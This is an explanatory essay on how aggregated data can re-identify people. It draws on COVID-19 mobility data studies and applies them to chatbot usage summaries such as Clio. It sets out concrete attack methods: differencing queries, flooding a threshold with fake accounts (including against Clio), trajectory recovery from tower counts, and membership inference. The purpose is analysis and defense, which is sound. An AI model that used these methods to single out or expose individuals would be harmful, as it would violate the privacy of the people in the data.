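# Re-identification risk in aggregated usage data: lessons from COVID-19 mobility data for detecting AI misuse

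## What is being compared, and what would count as re-identification?

Re-identification means linking a record or a statistic to a particular person, usually after someone has removed the names. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several companies published statistics drawn from phone location records so that health agencies could see whether people were staying at home. Google published its first Community Mobility Reports on 2 April 2020. They showed how daily visits to shops, parks, transit stations and workplaces had changed, by country and in many places by county. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes a process that Google designed so that nobody could derive a person's location, movements or contacts from the figures.

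Companies that run AI chatbots now do something similar with conversations. Each keeps a usage log, which stores prompts, replies, times, account details and any labels added by software, and some summarise the log to learn what people use the system for. In *URANIA*, a Google design for such summaries, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say one purpose is to find out whether people use a chatbot in ways that break its safety policies.

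A health agency may want to know how many people in a county went to work on Tuesday. It needs only the total, and would lose nothing if any one resident dropped out of the data. An AI developer or regulator wants to know whether anyone is misusing a system. Totals, such as the share of conversations that ask for help with fraud, can answer part of that question. But a developer that learns of fraud will usually want to stop it, which requires identifying the account and may mean singling out a particular person.

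The lessons from mobility data therefore can't simply be transferred to AI usage data, though there was early reason to expect some of them to carry over. *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* (2018) proposed several models for sharing phone records and said that none was a complete solution. It also suggested that some of the same difficulties would arise with other kinds of data, such as the web addresses people visit, which tend to be unique to a person much as their movements are.

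### The forms the data take

How much a dataset gives away depends first on how far its owner has moved from the original records. The examples below are invented.

| Form | Location data | Chatbot data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | A named account's GPS points, with times | A named account's conversations in full |
| Pseudonymised records | One phone's movements over a month, under a random code | One person's prompts over a month, under a random code |
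| Small groups | A count of the 11 people who went from one village to one hospital on Tuesday | A one-sentence description of 50 similar conversations |
| Large aggregates | The change in park visits across a county | The share of all conversations that concern programming |

Pseudonymised data cause the most confusion, because they look anonymous. A code replaces each person's name but still links their records, and together those records can identify them. A phone that spends every night in one house and every working day in one office reveals a home and a workplace, which is enough to identify most people. Prompts linked by a code can identify someone in the same way if one mentions their employer and another their street. European regulators settled the legal question in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (Article 29 Working Party, 2014), which states that "pseudonymisation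 is not a method of anonymisation".

Small groups and large aggregates differ in degree. In *Anonymization*, a 2024 review of the field, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues found that many attacks on summary statistics weaken quickly once the statistic covers more than a few thousand people. They also note that "aggregate" has no formal definition and doubt that it could easily be given one, since an attacker can sometimes rebuild the original records from counts alone.

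A location record is a list of events, each with a place and a time, while a conversation is free text with no natural columns. Older methods of anonymisation require someone to list in advance the attributes an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode, and make them less precise. This is hard for a month of movements, because a neighbour might have seen any of the stops. It is harder for free text, which has no fixed list of attributes to start from.

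### What counts as identifying someone

The most useful current definition comes from the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines define identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) lists 30 October 2026 as the closing date for the consultation.

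Under this definition, a person can be identified without being named. If only one person on a street is both wearing a black suit and walking a dog, "the person in the suit with the dog" identifies them, even if many others are wearing black suits or walking dogs. An account number likewise identifies its holder to the developer, who can suspend that account and no other. Misuse detection that ends in action against an account is therefore deliberate identification. The remaining questions are who gets identified, by whom, and how many bystanders the developer exposes in the process.

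Identification, and the leaks that lead up to it, come in several kinds:

- Singling out is isolating one person's record by a combination of attributes that nobody else shares, such as the only phone in a dataset that sleeps at a certain farmhouse.
- Linkage is matching a record to another dataset about the same person. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by comparing birth date, sex and postcode with the voter roll.
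- Membership inference is determining whether a person's data went into an aggregate. If an "anonymous" dataset describes a rowing club and one can tell that Alex is in it, then Alex rows. Replace the club with a clinic and the harm is plain.
- Attribute inference is learning a fact about a person from the data. A company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and elsewhere that a team of five of them costs €480,000. The sixth earns €70,000.
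- Reconstruction is rebuilding the underlying records from published totals. The US Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 census with 6 billion of the published statistics, and its chief scientist claimed that the result would allow re-identification of at least 17% of the population.

The rowing club and salary examples come from the EDPB, and Gadotti and colleagues describe the other two cases. Critics disputed the census figure, arguing that an attacker could not tell which of many candidate reconstructions was correct, and that guesses based on ordinary population statistics would be at least as good. A group that included Census Bureau staff later carried out an attack that reached 95% accuracy on the most vulnerable records, well above what such guessing achieves.

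That dispute depends on whether an inference about a person comes from their own data or from the population as a whole. Suppose a mobility report shows that nearly everyone in a town stayed home one Sunday. A stranger can now guess that any given resident stayed home, and will probably be right. The EDPB does not count this as a failure, because the guess rests on the population and would work equally well for a resident who owned no phone. Its draft suggests producing the statistic twice, once with the person's data and once without, to see whether the inference still works. If it does, including the person's data revealed nothing about them.

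To count as re-identification, an attack must also give the attacker information they can act on. If someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce, gets exactly one right, and can't tell which, the EDPB considers that nobody has been identified. If the attacker knows which one is right, that single success counts as re-identification, however large the dataset.

### Who might try

Five kinds of attacker come up repeatedly. Members of the public, including journalists, former partners and neighbours, see only what the company publishes but can combine it with any other information. What they already know about a target is called auxiliary information, and most attacks rely heavily on it. A curious employee may have access to the log itself, and a thief has access after a break-in. A court or government agency can demand records by law. The developer holds all the data from the start.

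The EDPB names all of these as possible attackers and cautions against dismissing any of them for lack of motive. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can also happen by accident or under compulsion. The board expects AI agents to further cut the time and cost of attacks, including the tedious work of gathering auxiliary information from scattered public sources.

Regulators have changed their minds about how much the developer's own knowledge should count. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, said that individual travel records with the names removed were still personal data for everybody as long as the original collector kept the raw version. Under the 2026 draft, which follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, whether data is personal is decided separately for each holder. A set of summaries may be anonymous for an outside researcher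 but personal for the company that still has the log. I think this is a more realistic view of the risk, but it means that calling data "anonymous" is meaningless without saying for whom.

### Why a minimum group size is not enough

The most intuitive protection is to publish nothing about groups that are too small. Sweeney turned this idea into a rule, k-anonymity, after her attack on the governor's records. The original rule requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on the attributes an outsider might know. The equivalent for statistics is a threshold. For example, a browser maker learns a measurement only if at least k users have sent the same one. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) presents a system of this kind, built for the browser company Brave. Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations, also discards small groups, and Liu and colleagues describe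 its protection as loosely based on k-anonymity.

A minimum group size can fail to protect individuals even when every query meets it. Gadotti and colleagues give the example of a city that answers statistical questions about its residents but refuses any that select fewer than five people. A researcher wants to know whether a man owns property, and he is the only man in the city with his birth date and postcode. She asks how many people own property, then how many people own property and are not men with that birth date and postcode. Both questions select thousands of people, so the city answers both. The difference between the answers is 1 if he owns property and 0 if he doesn't.

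Aggregated data can also reveal information about individuals when everyone in a group gives similar answers. If a manager learns that the whole team took part in a survey and that nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5, the manager knows that each member gave it 3 or less, however large the team is.

The most important weakness for chatbots is that the other members of the group may not be real. Suppose a developer publishes a short description of any group of at least 50 similar conversations. An attacker suspects that a certain woman has asked the chatbot about a rare illness, so he opens some accounts and submits 49 conversations about it, worded as she might word them. If no description appears, the group contains only his 49 conversations, and she probably never asked. If a description does appear, someone else supplied the fiftieth conversation, and if the topic is narrow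 enough, it was likely her. The attack works even though the developer has followed its own rule.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used this arrangement against a local copy of Clio. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) had already shown it working against FLoC, Google's advertising proposal, which grouped people into cohorts by their browsing so that each could hide among the others. Fake users could make a cohort large enough for the system to split it, leaving one real person in a new cohort with two fakes. Because the attacker had invented the fakes' browsing histories, they could approximate the real person's.

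Raising k makes the attack harder because it requires more accounts, but the attack still works the same way. Davidson and colleagues call fake participants "an unavoidable consequence of building any threshold aggregation system", and say that STAR does not try to prevent them. Defences have to come from outside the threshold rule, such as checks on who may open an account.

### Differential privacy

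Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different kind of protection in 2006. k-anonymity is a property of the data that come out. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces them, and the procedure has to involve chance. Let M be such a procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

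Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Any published result would have been nearly as likely without your data. This puts a number on the EDPB's with-and-without comparison. The definition makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so it holds even against someone who knows or made up everyone else's data. It also protects everyone equally, including a person who is misusing the system.

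Epsilon (ε) limits how much your data can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0, the output would be equally likely with or without your data, so it would carry no information about anyone. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, your data can make an output at most three times as likely. Dwork and Adam Smith suggested ln 3 as the upper limit for safe use, but called the choice a social question, and there is no agreed standard. In 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, finalised guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, using a vendor's guarantee that re-identification is impossible as an example of such a claim. Epsilon describes the worst case, and a realistic attacker may learn much less than it allows.

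Delta (δ) is an allowance for exceptions. A procedure that did nothing most of the time, but published the entire log with probability δ, would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny. Google's mobility reports could use δ = 0 because the list of counties and place categories was fixed in advance and Google added noise to every cell, including the empty ones. DpMobilityReport's *Differential Privacy*, the documentation of a software package for mobility statistics, explains that if a report lists only the places someone visited, listing a place reveals a visit. The topics people might raise with a chatbot can't all be listed in advance, and methods that discover categories from the data generally need a δ above 0.

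The simplest way to meet the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. This distribution is a symmetrical peak centred on zero, with density at x proportional to exp(−|x|/b). The scale b is the statistic's sensitivity, the most that one person can change it, divided by ε. For a count of people the sensitivity is 1, so b is 1/ε. One person can therefore shift the peak by at most 1, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(1/b), or e^ε, as the definition requires.

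For visits at county level, Aktay and colleagues used ε = 0.22 for each count, which gives the noise a scale of 1/0.22, or about 4.55, and a standard deviation of about 6.43. If 1,000 people in a county visited a park, the noisy count will fall within 10 of the true count about 89% of the time. That is an error of 1% or less, which a health agency can tolerate. An attacker who already knows that 999 of them visited may want to know whether one more person did. The true count is either 999 or 1,000, and no noisy value is more than e^0.22, or about 1.25, times as likely under one as under the other. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore end up at most 55% sure. The same noise on a true count of 10 would often make the figure useless.

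The same limit applies to the attacker with 49 invented conversations. If the developer adds this noise to the group's size and publishes only when the noisy size reaches 50, publication happens 50% of the time with the woman's conversation in the group and 40% of the time without it. Under the plain threshold, those figures were 100% and 0%. The noise limits only what the attacker can learn from whether the description is published. If the description itself draws on what she wrote, it needs a separate guarantee.

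### Adding up releases, and working on the results

Privacy losses add up. If a company publishes one output with ε = 0.22 and another with ε = 0.11 from the same people's data, the two together have an ε of at most 0.33. This property is called composition. K-anonymity lacks it, so two k-anonymous releases can identify someone when combined. In Google's reports, a person could count towards at most four figures a day for visits to public places at each of three geographic levels. Each figure had an ε of 0.11, 0.11 or 0.22, depending on the level. The total privacy loss for one person's visits in a day was therefore at most 4 × (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.22) = 1.76. In the worst case, that would raise the attacker's confidence from 50% to about 85%.

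The addition reflects a real risk. If Google had published the same park count a hundred times with fresh noise each time, an attacker could have averaged the results, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 6.43 to 0.64. The attacker could then have correctly guessed whether the true count was 999 or 1,000 nearly four times in five.

Later computation, by contrast, uses no more of the privacy budget. Once an output satisfies differential privacy, further processing cannot weaken the guarantee, provided it does not go back to the original data. Google computed its percentage changes from the noisy counts, so that step used no more of the budget. Liu and colleagues rely on the same property when they have a language model write a summary from keywords that a noisy procedure has already chosen. The model never sees the conversations at that stage, so nothing it writes can weaken the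 guarantee.

All of this concerns only the data a company releases. The company that adds the noise usually keeps the exact records, so an employee, a thief or a court that gains access to the usage log can read the prompts, and no ε limits what they learn. A stricter version, local differential privacy, adds the noise on the user's device before anything is sent. That can work for counting park visits, but a chatbot needs to receive the actual question to answer it.

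## How can a person be found in location data?

Pseudonymised phone records still list where each phone was and when. In their 2013 paper *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues measured how distinctive such lists are. They used 15 months of records from 2006 and 2007, covering about 1.5 million people in a small European country, according to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the study for reporters. Each record gave an antenna and an hour, such as the harbour antenna between 8 and 9 on a Tuesday morning.

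A few points from a person's location trace single that person out if no other trace in the dataset contains all of them. A dataset's unicity is the share of people who are singled out by points drawn at random from their own traces. With four points, unicity was 95%.

Rough arithmetic helps explain why four points can single someone out. Suppose one person in 100 was near the harbour antenna at that hour, and one in 100 was at each of three other places at three other times. If these were independent, only one person in 100 million would match all four. Real movements overlap more, because neighbours and colleagues are often in similar places at similar times, but 1.5 million people is still far fewer than 100 million.

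Making the data coarser helped only a little. De Montjoye and colleagues found that unicity, the share of people who can be singled out, falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data with a tenth of the detail would still single out about four-fifths as many people. Results vary between datasets. In phone records from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and more points raised this to about 80% at most.

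### Does a larger crowd hide people?

A national operator may have 20 million customers, and each additional customer makes it more likely that someone else shares your four points. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam and colleagues estimated that unicity, the share of people whose points are unique to them, would drop to about 1% in a dataset of that size, which would make re-identification a minor worry.

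Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested that claim in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. They used three months of phone records from 1 million people, with positions accurate to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. They drew random samples of different sizes to measure how unicity changes with population size. With three points, unicity fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among the full million. At that size, it was 98% with four points and 69% with two.

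El Emam's estimate was so much lower because his method assumes that everyone in the population either has a unique trace or shares it with exactly one other person. Anyone whose match falls outside a sample will look unique in it, so a sample can greatly exaggerate unicity. Farzanehfar and colleagues applied the method to their own data, where two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. Let α be the share of the full million who are truly unique. A match would be missing from the sample 80% of the time, so 0.86 = α + 0.8(1 − α), which gives α = 0.3. The method therefore predicts 30% for the million, but the measured figure was about 70%. In reality, the groups of people who share a trace vary in size. Someone who shares a trace with fifty others will almost certainly have a match in the sample, so people who look unique there are more likely to be unique in the population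 than the method assumes.

The researchers' statistical model estimates unicity at 93% with four points in a dataset of 60 million people. They also derived a lower bound that doesn't depend on the model. Unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the decline measured near 1 million people must run below the true curve. At 60 million, this gives a lower bound of 22% for four points and 87% for five. The argument treats people's traces as independent, which is false for couples who travel together, though the researchers consider such links negligible at this scale. Even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. Unicity does fall as the population grows, as El Emam said, but much more slowly than he estimated.

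The same study shows that a person can stand out without an unusual routine, because a handful of ordinary places at ordinary hours is a rare combination. When the researchers shuffled the times within each trace, pairing each place with a random hour from the same trace, unicity barely changed.

Unicity has a blind spot, however. It treats a person with a single lookalike as safe, although an attacker who guessed between the two would be right half the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, use a measure that gives credit for such guesses. If |S(x)| is the number of people who fit what the attacker knows about person x, the correctness of an attack on n people is

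κ = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|.

For three people who all look alike, κ is 1/3. Rocher and colleagues found that two parameters largely determine how κ falls as n grows: the average amount of information in what the attacker knows, and how common rare combinations are. A few measurements on small groups are enough to estimate both, and a formula then forecasts κ for larger groups. For example, an attack that identifies 99% of targets among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should identify only about 21% among 10,000.

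A high score in a small experiment can therefore be weak evidence that a method works on a large population. In tests on populations ten times larger than those measured, the formula's forecasts had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points for attacks that use a few known data points, and 10.2 for machine-learning attacks that work from imprecise information. Rocher and colleagues report that methods based on location traces or faces have scaled to large populations, while a method that identifies authors by their writing style quickly loses accuracy beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. They also warn that even an average correctness of 5% leaves some people identifiable, and the formula cannot show which ones.

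### From a unique trace to a name

None of these studies identified anyone by name. Someone who holds a unique trace knows only that one phone visited certain antennas at certain times. To attach a name to it, they need correct places and times for a known person, who must also be in the dataset.

Researchers measuring unicity draw the points from the trace itself, which guarantees a match. A real attacker relies on a photograph or a memory and may get the hour wrong. The phone may also have logged nothing at that moment because its owner wasn't using it. If the dataset covers only one of a country's operators, the one trace that fits might belong to a stranger. A unicity of 95% does not mean a 95% chance of being identified, though people often report it that way. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, for instance, describes the 2013 result as a way to identify users with 95% accuracy.

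The information an attacker needs is often easy to find. Dozens of people know where most people live and work. The same review cites an earlier finding by Hui Zang and a colleague that an attacker with home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of an operator's users from their two most visited towers. That is well below 95%, but it doesn't require anyone to have observed the target's movements.

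Location data has also exposed real people. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how press photographs of celebrities in New York often showed their taxi's number, which could be used to look up the trip in published taxi records. The publisher had replaced the taxi numbers with codes, but so poorly that outsiders could reverse them, so the exposure was due as much to poor coding as to distinctive movements. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case, in which a senior priest resigned after a campaign group matched his phone with location data from the dating app Grindr and outed him as gay.

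An attacker may not need exact location points to find a person. In *Expanding the attack surface*, Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) tested an attack that recognises people by a profile of their behaviour. Its accuracy on location data fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

I read unicity as a measure of how little an attacker would need to know to single someone out. How many people an attacker could name depends on what that attacker can find out, so it can't be determined from the dataset alone. Under the EDPB's draft definition, a person can be identified without being named.

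### Rebuilding paths from counts

Phone operators responded to this research by releasing counts instead of traces, such as how many phones each tower served in each half hour. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can still reassemble many of the traces from these counts without knowing anything about the people in the data.

The attacker begins by turning the counts into unlabelled positions. If tower A served two phones at 9:00 and tower B served one, the positions are A, A and B. The counts for 9:30 give three more. The attacker now has to decide which of the new positions continues which of the old paths. Every possible link gets a cost, which is low if one person could plausibly account for both positions. The attacker then looks for the complete set of links with the lowest total:

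minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the penalty for continuing path i to position j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker makes that link and 0 if not. The attacker must link each path to exactly one position and each position to exactly one path. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the set of links with the lowest total penalty.

What remains is to choose sensible costs, and Xu and colleagues used a different rule for each of three situations.

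People mostly stay put at night, so for those hours Xu and colleagues score each possible next location by its distance from the path's last position. In one of the two datasets they used, 62% of people connected to a single base station between midnight and 6 a.m., and in the other 88% did.

During the day, the attacker assumes that people keep moving in the same direction and at the same speed. If a path was at qₜ₋₁ and is now at qₜ, its predicted next position is qₜ + (qₜ − qₜ₋₁), and the attacker prefers next positions closer to that prediction. For example, suppose two people walk towards each other along a row of four towers, a kilometre apart. The counts show one phone each at towers 1 and 4, then one each at towers 2 and 3, then one each at 2 and 3 again. Either the walkers have passed each other or both have stopped. The predicted next position is tower 3 for the person who started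 at tower 1, and tower 2 for the other, so the attacker concludes that they passed. If they had in fact stopped to talk, the attacker would attach the rest of each person's day to the other person's path.

The last task is to join the days together, using the fact that one person's days tend to resemble each other. For a day's path U, let H(U) be its entropy, which measures how widely the person's time is spread over different towers. The cost of joining path U on Monday to path V on Tuesday is

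G = H(U + V) − [H(U) + H(V)]/2,

where U + V is the combined path. Someone who divides Monday equally between a home tower and an office tower has an entropy of 1 bit. If a Tuesday path has the same division between the same towers, the combined path also has an entropy of 1 bit, and the cost is 0. If the Tuesday path is divided equally between two different towers, the combined path has an entropy of 2 bits, and the cost is 1.

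Xu and colleagues tested the attack on records from a major Chinese city with more than 8,000 base stations. One dataset covered 15,500 users of a mobile app for two weeks, and the other covered 100,000 customers of a phone operator for one week. The researchers converted both datasets into half-hourly counts, ran the attack, and compared the results with the real traces. The recovered paths were correct at 91% of points in the app data and 73% in the operator data.

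Guessing that app users never left their most visited tower would have been right about 76% of the time, so the 91% accuracy on the app data is less impressive than it looks. The same guess would have been right only 36% of the time on the operator data, which makes the 73% accuracy there the stronger result. But that result is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the same paper, where accuracy on the operator data was about 99% for 1,000 people and only about 50% for 100,000, the size of the full dataset.

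The scoring also used information an attacker wouldn't have, because the researchers compared each recovered path with the real path it most resembled. Without the real paths, an attacker cannot tell which parts of a recovered path are wrong. A path that joins one person's Monday to another's Tuesday may be unique even though nobody followed it.

Publishing coarser counts had mixed effects. Replacing the original areas with administrative districts, each containing about 100 base stations, raised accuracy from 73% to 89%, probably because movements between large areas are more predictable. It also made the paths less distinctive, with a path's two most common places singling it out 62% of the time, down from 95%. Using three-hour periods instead of half hours raised accuracy to 82% but did not make the paths less distinctive. Larger areas therefore give some protection against the final step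 of naming someone, but longer periods give almost none.

The attack yields a path with no name on it. At best, this path is as useful as a pseudonymised trace, and the attacker still has to find out who lives at one end and works at the other.

Xu's datasets are private, and the paper leaves out many details of the method. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) therefore rebuilt the attack from scratch for *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* and released their code. They tested the attack on public GPS traces of people in Beijing, from Microsoft's GeoLife collection, and public traces of taxis in Porto. The original method got at most 41% of points right. An improved version reached 54% on the Beijing data and 32% on the Porto data.

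The new version removes some of the original's cruder assumptions. It applies the stay-put rule only to the first step after midnight, since some people travel at night. It records the moves between places it has already inferred, so it can follow a curving railway where the original would have predicted a straight line. When joining days, it compares each new day with the previous three, so one unusual day has less effect on the result. It also produces results a day at a time, which lets an attacker start on a dataset too large to process as a whole.

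D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the leak is real but smaller than the original accuracy figures suggest. Their comparison is imperfect. The Beijing tests covered only 37 to 43 people, and the researchers had to shift their traces onto common dates and fill gaps by repeating the last known position. Taxi movements also don't follow most people's daily pattern of commuting and going home to sleep. But small groups should be easy, since Xu and colleagues reported 99% accuracy for 1,000 people. Accuracy of 54% with 37 people suggests that the attack depends heavily on complete records of people with regular habits.

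Whether a person can be found also depends on the form of the published table. The same people must appear in every count, at regular intervals throughout the day. A publisher that leaves out small counts, or counts only phones in active use, breaks that condition because the number of positions then changes from one half hour to the next.

### Was this person counted?

Membership inference means trying to determine only whether a particular person is among those counted. This matters most when the table covers a sensitive group. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017), the first study of such attacks on location counts, gives the example of Alzheimer's patients.

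The attacker makes many practice tables, half of which include the target's movements, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The attacker then uses the classifier to predict whether the published table includes the target. The researchers measured the classifier's performance by its AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random table with the target above a random table without. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. They tested the attack on four weeks of journeys by the 10,000 most-used Oyster cards, the travel cards of London's public transport, and on three weeks of movements by 534 San Francisco taxis.

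The results depended first on what the attacker already knew. In one version, the attacker knew the real movements of 1,100 of the London travellers, including the target, for that week, as a rival phone company might. The AUC was 0.99 for groups of 10 people and 0.83 for groups of 100, but for groups of 1,000 it was on average close to the level expected from guessing.

In another version, the attacker had earlier tables for the same groups and knew which tables included the target. Even large groups then gave almost no protection, with an AUC of 0.99 for groups of 9,500. When the earlier tables came from different groups, the AUC fell to 0.78 for groups of 100 and to about the level of guessing for groups of 1,000. The scenario behind the 0.99 is far-fetched because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the attacker would need hundreds of past tables labelled with the target's presence or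 absence, and nobody has reason to publish such labels.

Regular habits made people easier to detect. With known groups of 1,000 London travellers, the AUC was 0.97 for a table covering a Monday and 0.80 for one covering a Saturday. Taxis move less regularly because they go wherever their passengers want, and the best classifier's AUC was only 0.57 with known groups of 500 taxis.

Most attackers would struggle to get the traces of other people that they need, so Guan and colleagues used artificial ones. A published table shows how popular each place is, how busy each hour is, and roughly how many visits the average person makes. Their attacker uses these figures to generate artificial travellers, each of whom moves around a cluster of neighbouring places, and builds the practice tables from them. The tables are made in pairs that differ only in whether they include the target or a random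 traveller, which helps the classifier focus on the difference the target makes.

"Zero auxiliary knowledge" in the paper's title refers only to knowledge about people other than the target. The attacker still needs to know some of the target's visits and when they happened. The attack scored below 0.6 when the researchers supplied the places without the times, so knowing where somebody lives and works is not enough.

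With that knowledge, the attack did as well as the older one. On counts for 1,000 people, it scored 0.99 both on phone records from a Latin American city and on located tweets from Milan. It worked well on the phone records because most counts were zero or close to it. The table covered about 500 towers and 720 hours, or about 360,000 counts, for only 1,000 people. If the target was at a tower during an hour with a count of zero, the target is not in the data. Hiding all counts of 5 or less defeated the attack, but it also erased 99% of the nonzero counts.

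Adding enough noise works, and the amount needed depends on the unit of privacy, which is what a differential privacy guarantee covers. A guarantee for a single visit needs little noise, because one visit changes one count by 1. For a person's whole day, the noise has to hide every visit made that day. Guan and colleagues capped these visits at 20 for the phone data, so a whole-day guarantee needs 20 times as much noise for the same ε.

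The weaker guarantee offers little protection against someone who knows many of the target's visits. If an attacker knows 100 visits and adds up the 100 matching counts, the target's presence raises the total by 100. At ε = 1 per visit, the noise in that total has a standard deviation of only about 14, though other people's movements add further uncertainty. In the experiments on phone data, the attack still scored above 0.97 with this noise added and counts of 1 hidden. It scored 0.84 when the attacker knew only a tenth of the target's visits, and 0.66 against one person with nine recorded visits when the attacker knew just one of them. With the stronger guarantee, which covered a person's day at ε = 1 or less, the score fell below 0.55.

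Pyrgelis and colleagues had already found that stronger privacy guarantees can make counts much less accurate. When they added enough Laplace noise to the London counts to cover a traveller's whole week at ε = 1, the average error was about 82 times the size of the counts. More specialised methods brought the error below the size of the counts, but protected people less well. Attackers could also adapt by adding the same kind of noise to their practice tables. At ε = 10, this removed up to 83% of the protection that one defence had given against attackers who practised on tables without noise.

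A high AUC can exaggerate what an attacker would learn from a single published table. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks tables, but the attacker has only one table and must decide yes or no. On the Milan data with noise at ε = 1 per visit, Guan's attack had an AUC of at least 0.9 but was right only 59% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. On the phone data it was right 91% of the time.

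These tests also included the target in exactly half the tables, but in practice a target is usually less likely to be included. The phone dataset held about 11,000 people, of whom 1,000 went into each table, so a randomly chosen person had about one chance in 11 of being included. At those odds, an attacker who is right 90% of the time, whether the target is present or absent, would be wrong slightly more than half the times they declared the target present. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has reason to think the target is in the table.

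The table below sets out what each attack requires and what it produces.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a trace, as in *Unique in the Crowd* and Farzanehfar and colleagues | Pseudonymised traces; a few correct places and times for a known person; that person's presence in the data | A name for an entire trace |
| Rebuilding paths (Xu and colleagues; D'Silva and colleagues) | Accurate counts of the same people at every interval; the location of each tower; people with regular habits | A path without a name, partly wrong |
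| Membership inference (Pyrgelis and colleagues) | The target's movements and those of many other people, or past tables with known membership; small groups or regular habits | Presence only |
| Membership inference (Guan and colleagues) | Some of the target's visits, with times; the location of each area; detailed counts with little noise | Presence only |

An attacker could in principle combine these attacks by confirming that someone is in a table, rebuilding the paths in it, and using the person's known home and workplace to pick out their path. None of these studies combined them, and errors would accumulate at each stage. Membership inference alone reveals little about the target's movements, and the attacker has to know some of those movements beforehand.

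## Did the COVID-19 mobility releases protect the people in them?

The attacks described so far work best on counts for many small areas over short periods, with little or no noise. Most of the public mobility figures from 2020 were much coarser. A typical figure covered a whole county or city for a whole day and showed only the change in activity from before the pandemic. But the companies protected these figures in quite different ways, and some of their partners received far more detailed data than the public did.

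### Thresholds, supervision and noise

Apple (2020) released its figures on 14 April 2020, for major cities and 63 countries or regions. It counted how often people asked Apple Maps for directions by car, on foot or by public transport, and published the change in that number. Apple did not mention adding noise. It set a minimum number of requests per day, and said that Maps stores requests under random identifiers that keep resetting, so the company has no history of anyone's trips.

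If those identifiers prevent Apple from telling whether two requests came from the same person, Apple can't limit how much one person adds to a count, which a differential privacy guarantee for a whole person requires. The minimum also applied to requests rather than people, so a single courier could supply dozens of the requests counted toward it, though this hardly matters in a city of millions.

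Phone operators hold much richer records. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) describes how the operator TELUS let the national public health agency study data from 9 million devices. TELUS replaced phone and SIM numbers with codes and kept the device-level records on its own platform. Seven government employees could query the records but could take away only totals. Each total covered at least 20 devices, at least a full day and at least a census subdivision, which is roughly a municipality. TELUS checked every table before releasing it. A second supplier, BlueDot, sent the agency totals drawn from phone apps, including the number of devices at places such as hospitals. BlueDot's minimum was 5 devices until January 2022, when the agency asked for 20.

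After 12 complaints, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found no "serious possibility", the test in Canadian law, that anyone could use the agency's data to identify a person. It judged the whole arrangement, relying on the group sizes, contracts that forbade re-identification, monitoring and the agency's lack of any motive to identify people. It did not report any attempt to attack the data. A minimum group size of 20 would not stop someone from subtracting one total from another to get the figure for a smaller group. The seven employees could also view pseudonymised traces, in which a few known places and times are enough to single someone out. Supervision is a reasonable safeguard when seven accountable people have access, but it would be useless for a file that anyone can download.

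Facebook and Google published detailed regional figures publicly and added noise to them. *Protecting privacy in Facebook mobility data during the COVID-19 response* (Herdağdelen, Dow and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's Movement Range Maps, which gave two figures a day for regions about the size of a US county. One was the share of people who stayed all day within a single square about 600 metres across. The other measured how many such squares people visited on average.

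One person can change the number of people who stayed put by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1 gives that count an ε of 1. One person can change the total number of squares visited by much more, since a delivery driver might visit hundreds. Facebook therefore counted at most 200 squares per person, and for an ε of 1 it needed noise up to 200 times as large. In a region with 300 users, that much noise would typically shift the average number of squares visited per person by nearly one. With 30,000 users, it would shift the average by about a hundredth of a square. Together, the count and the average have an ε of 2 for one person's day.

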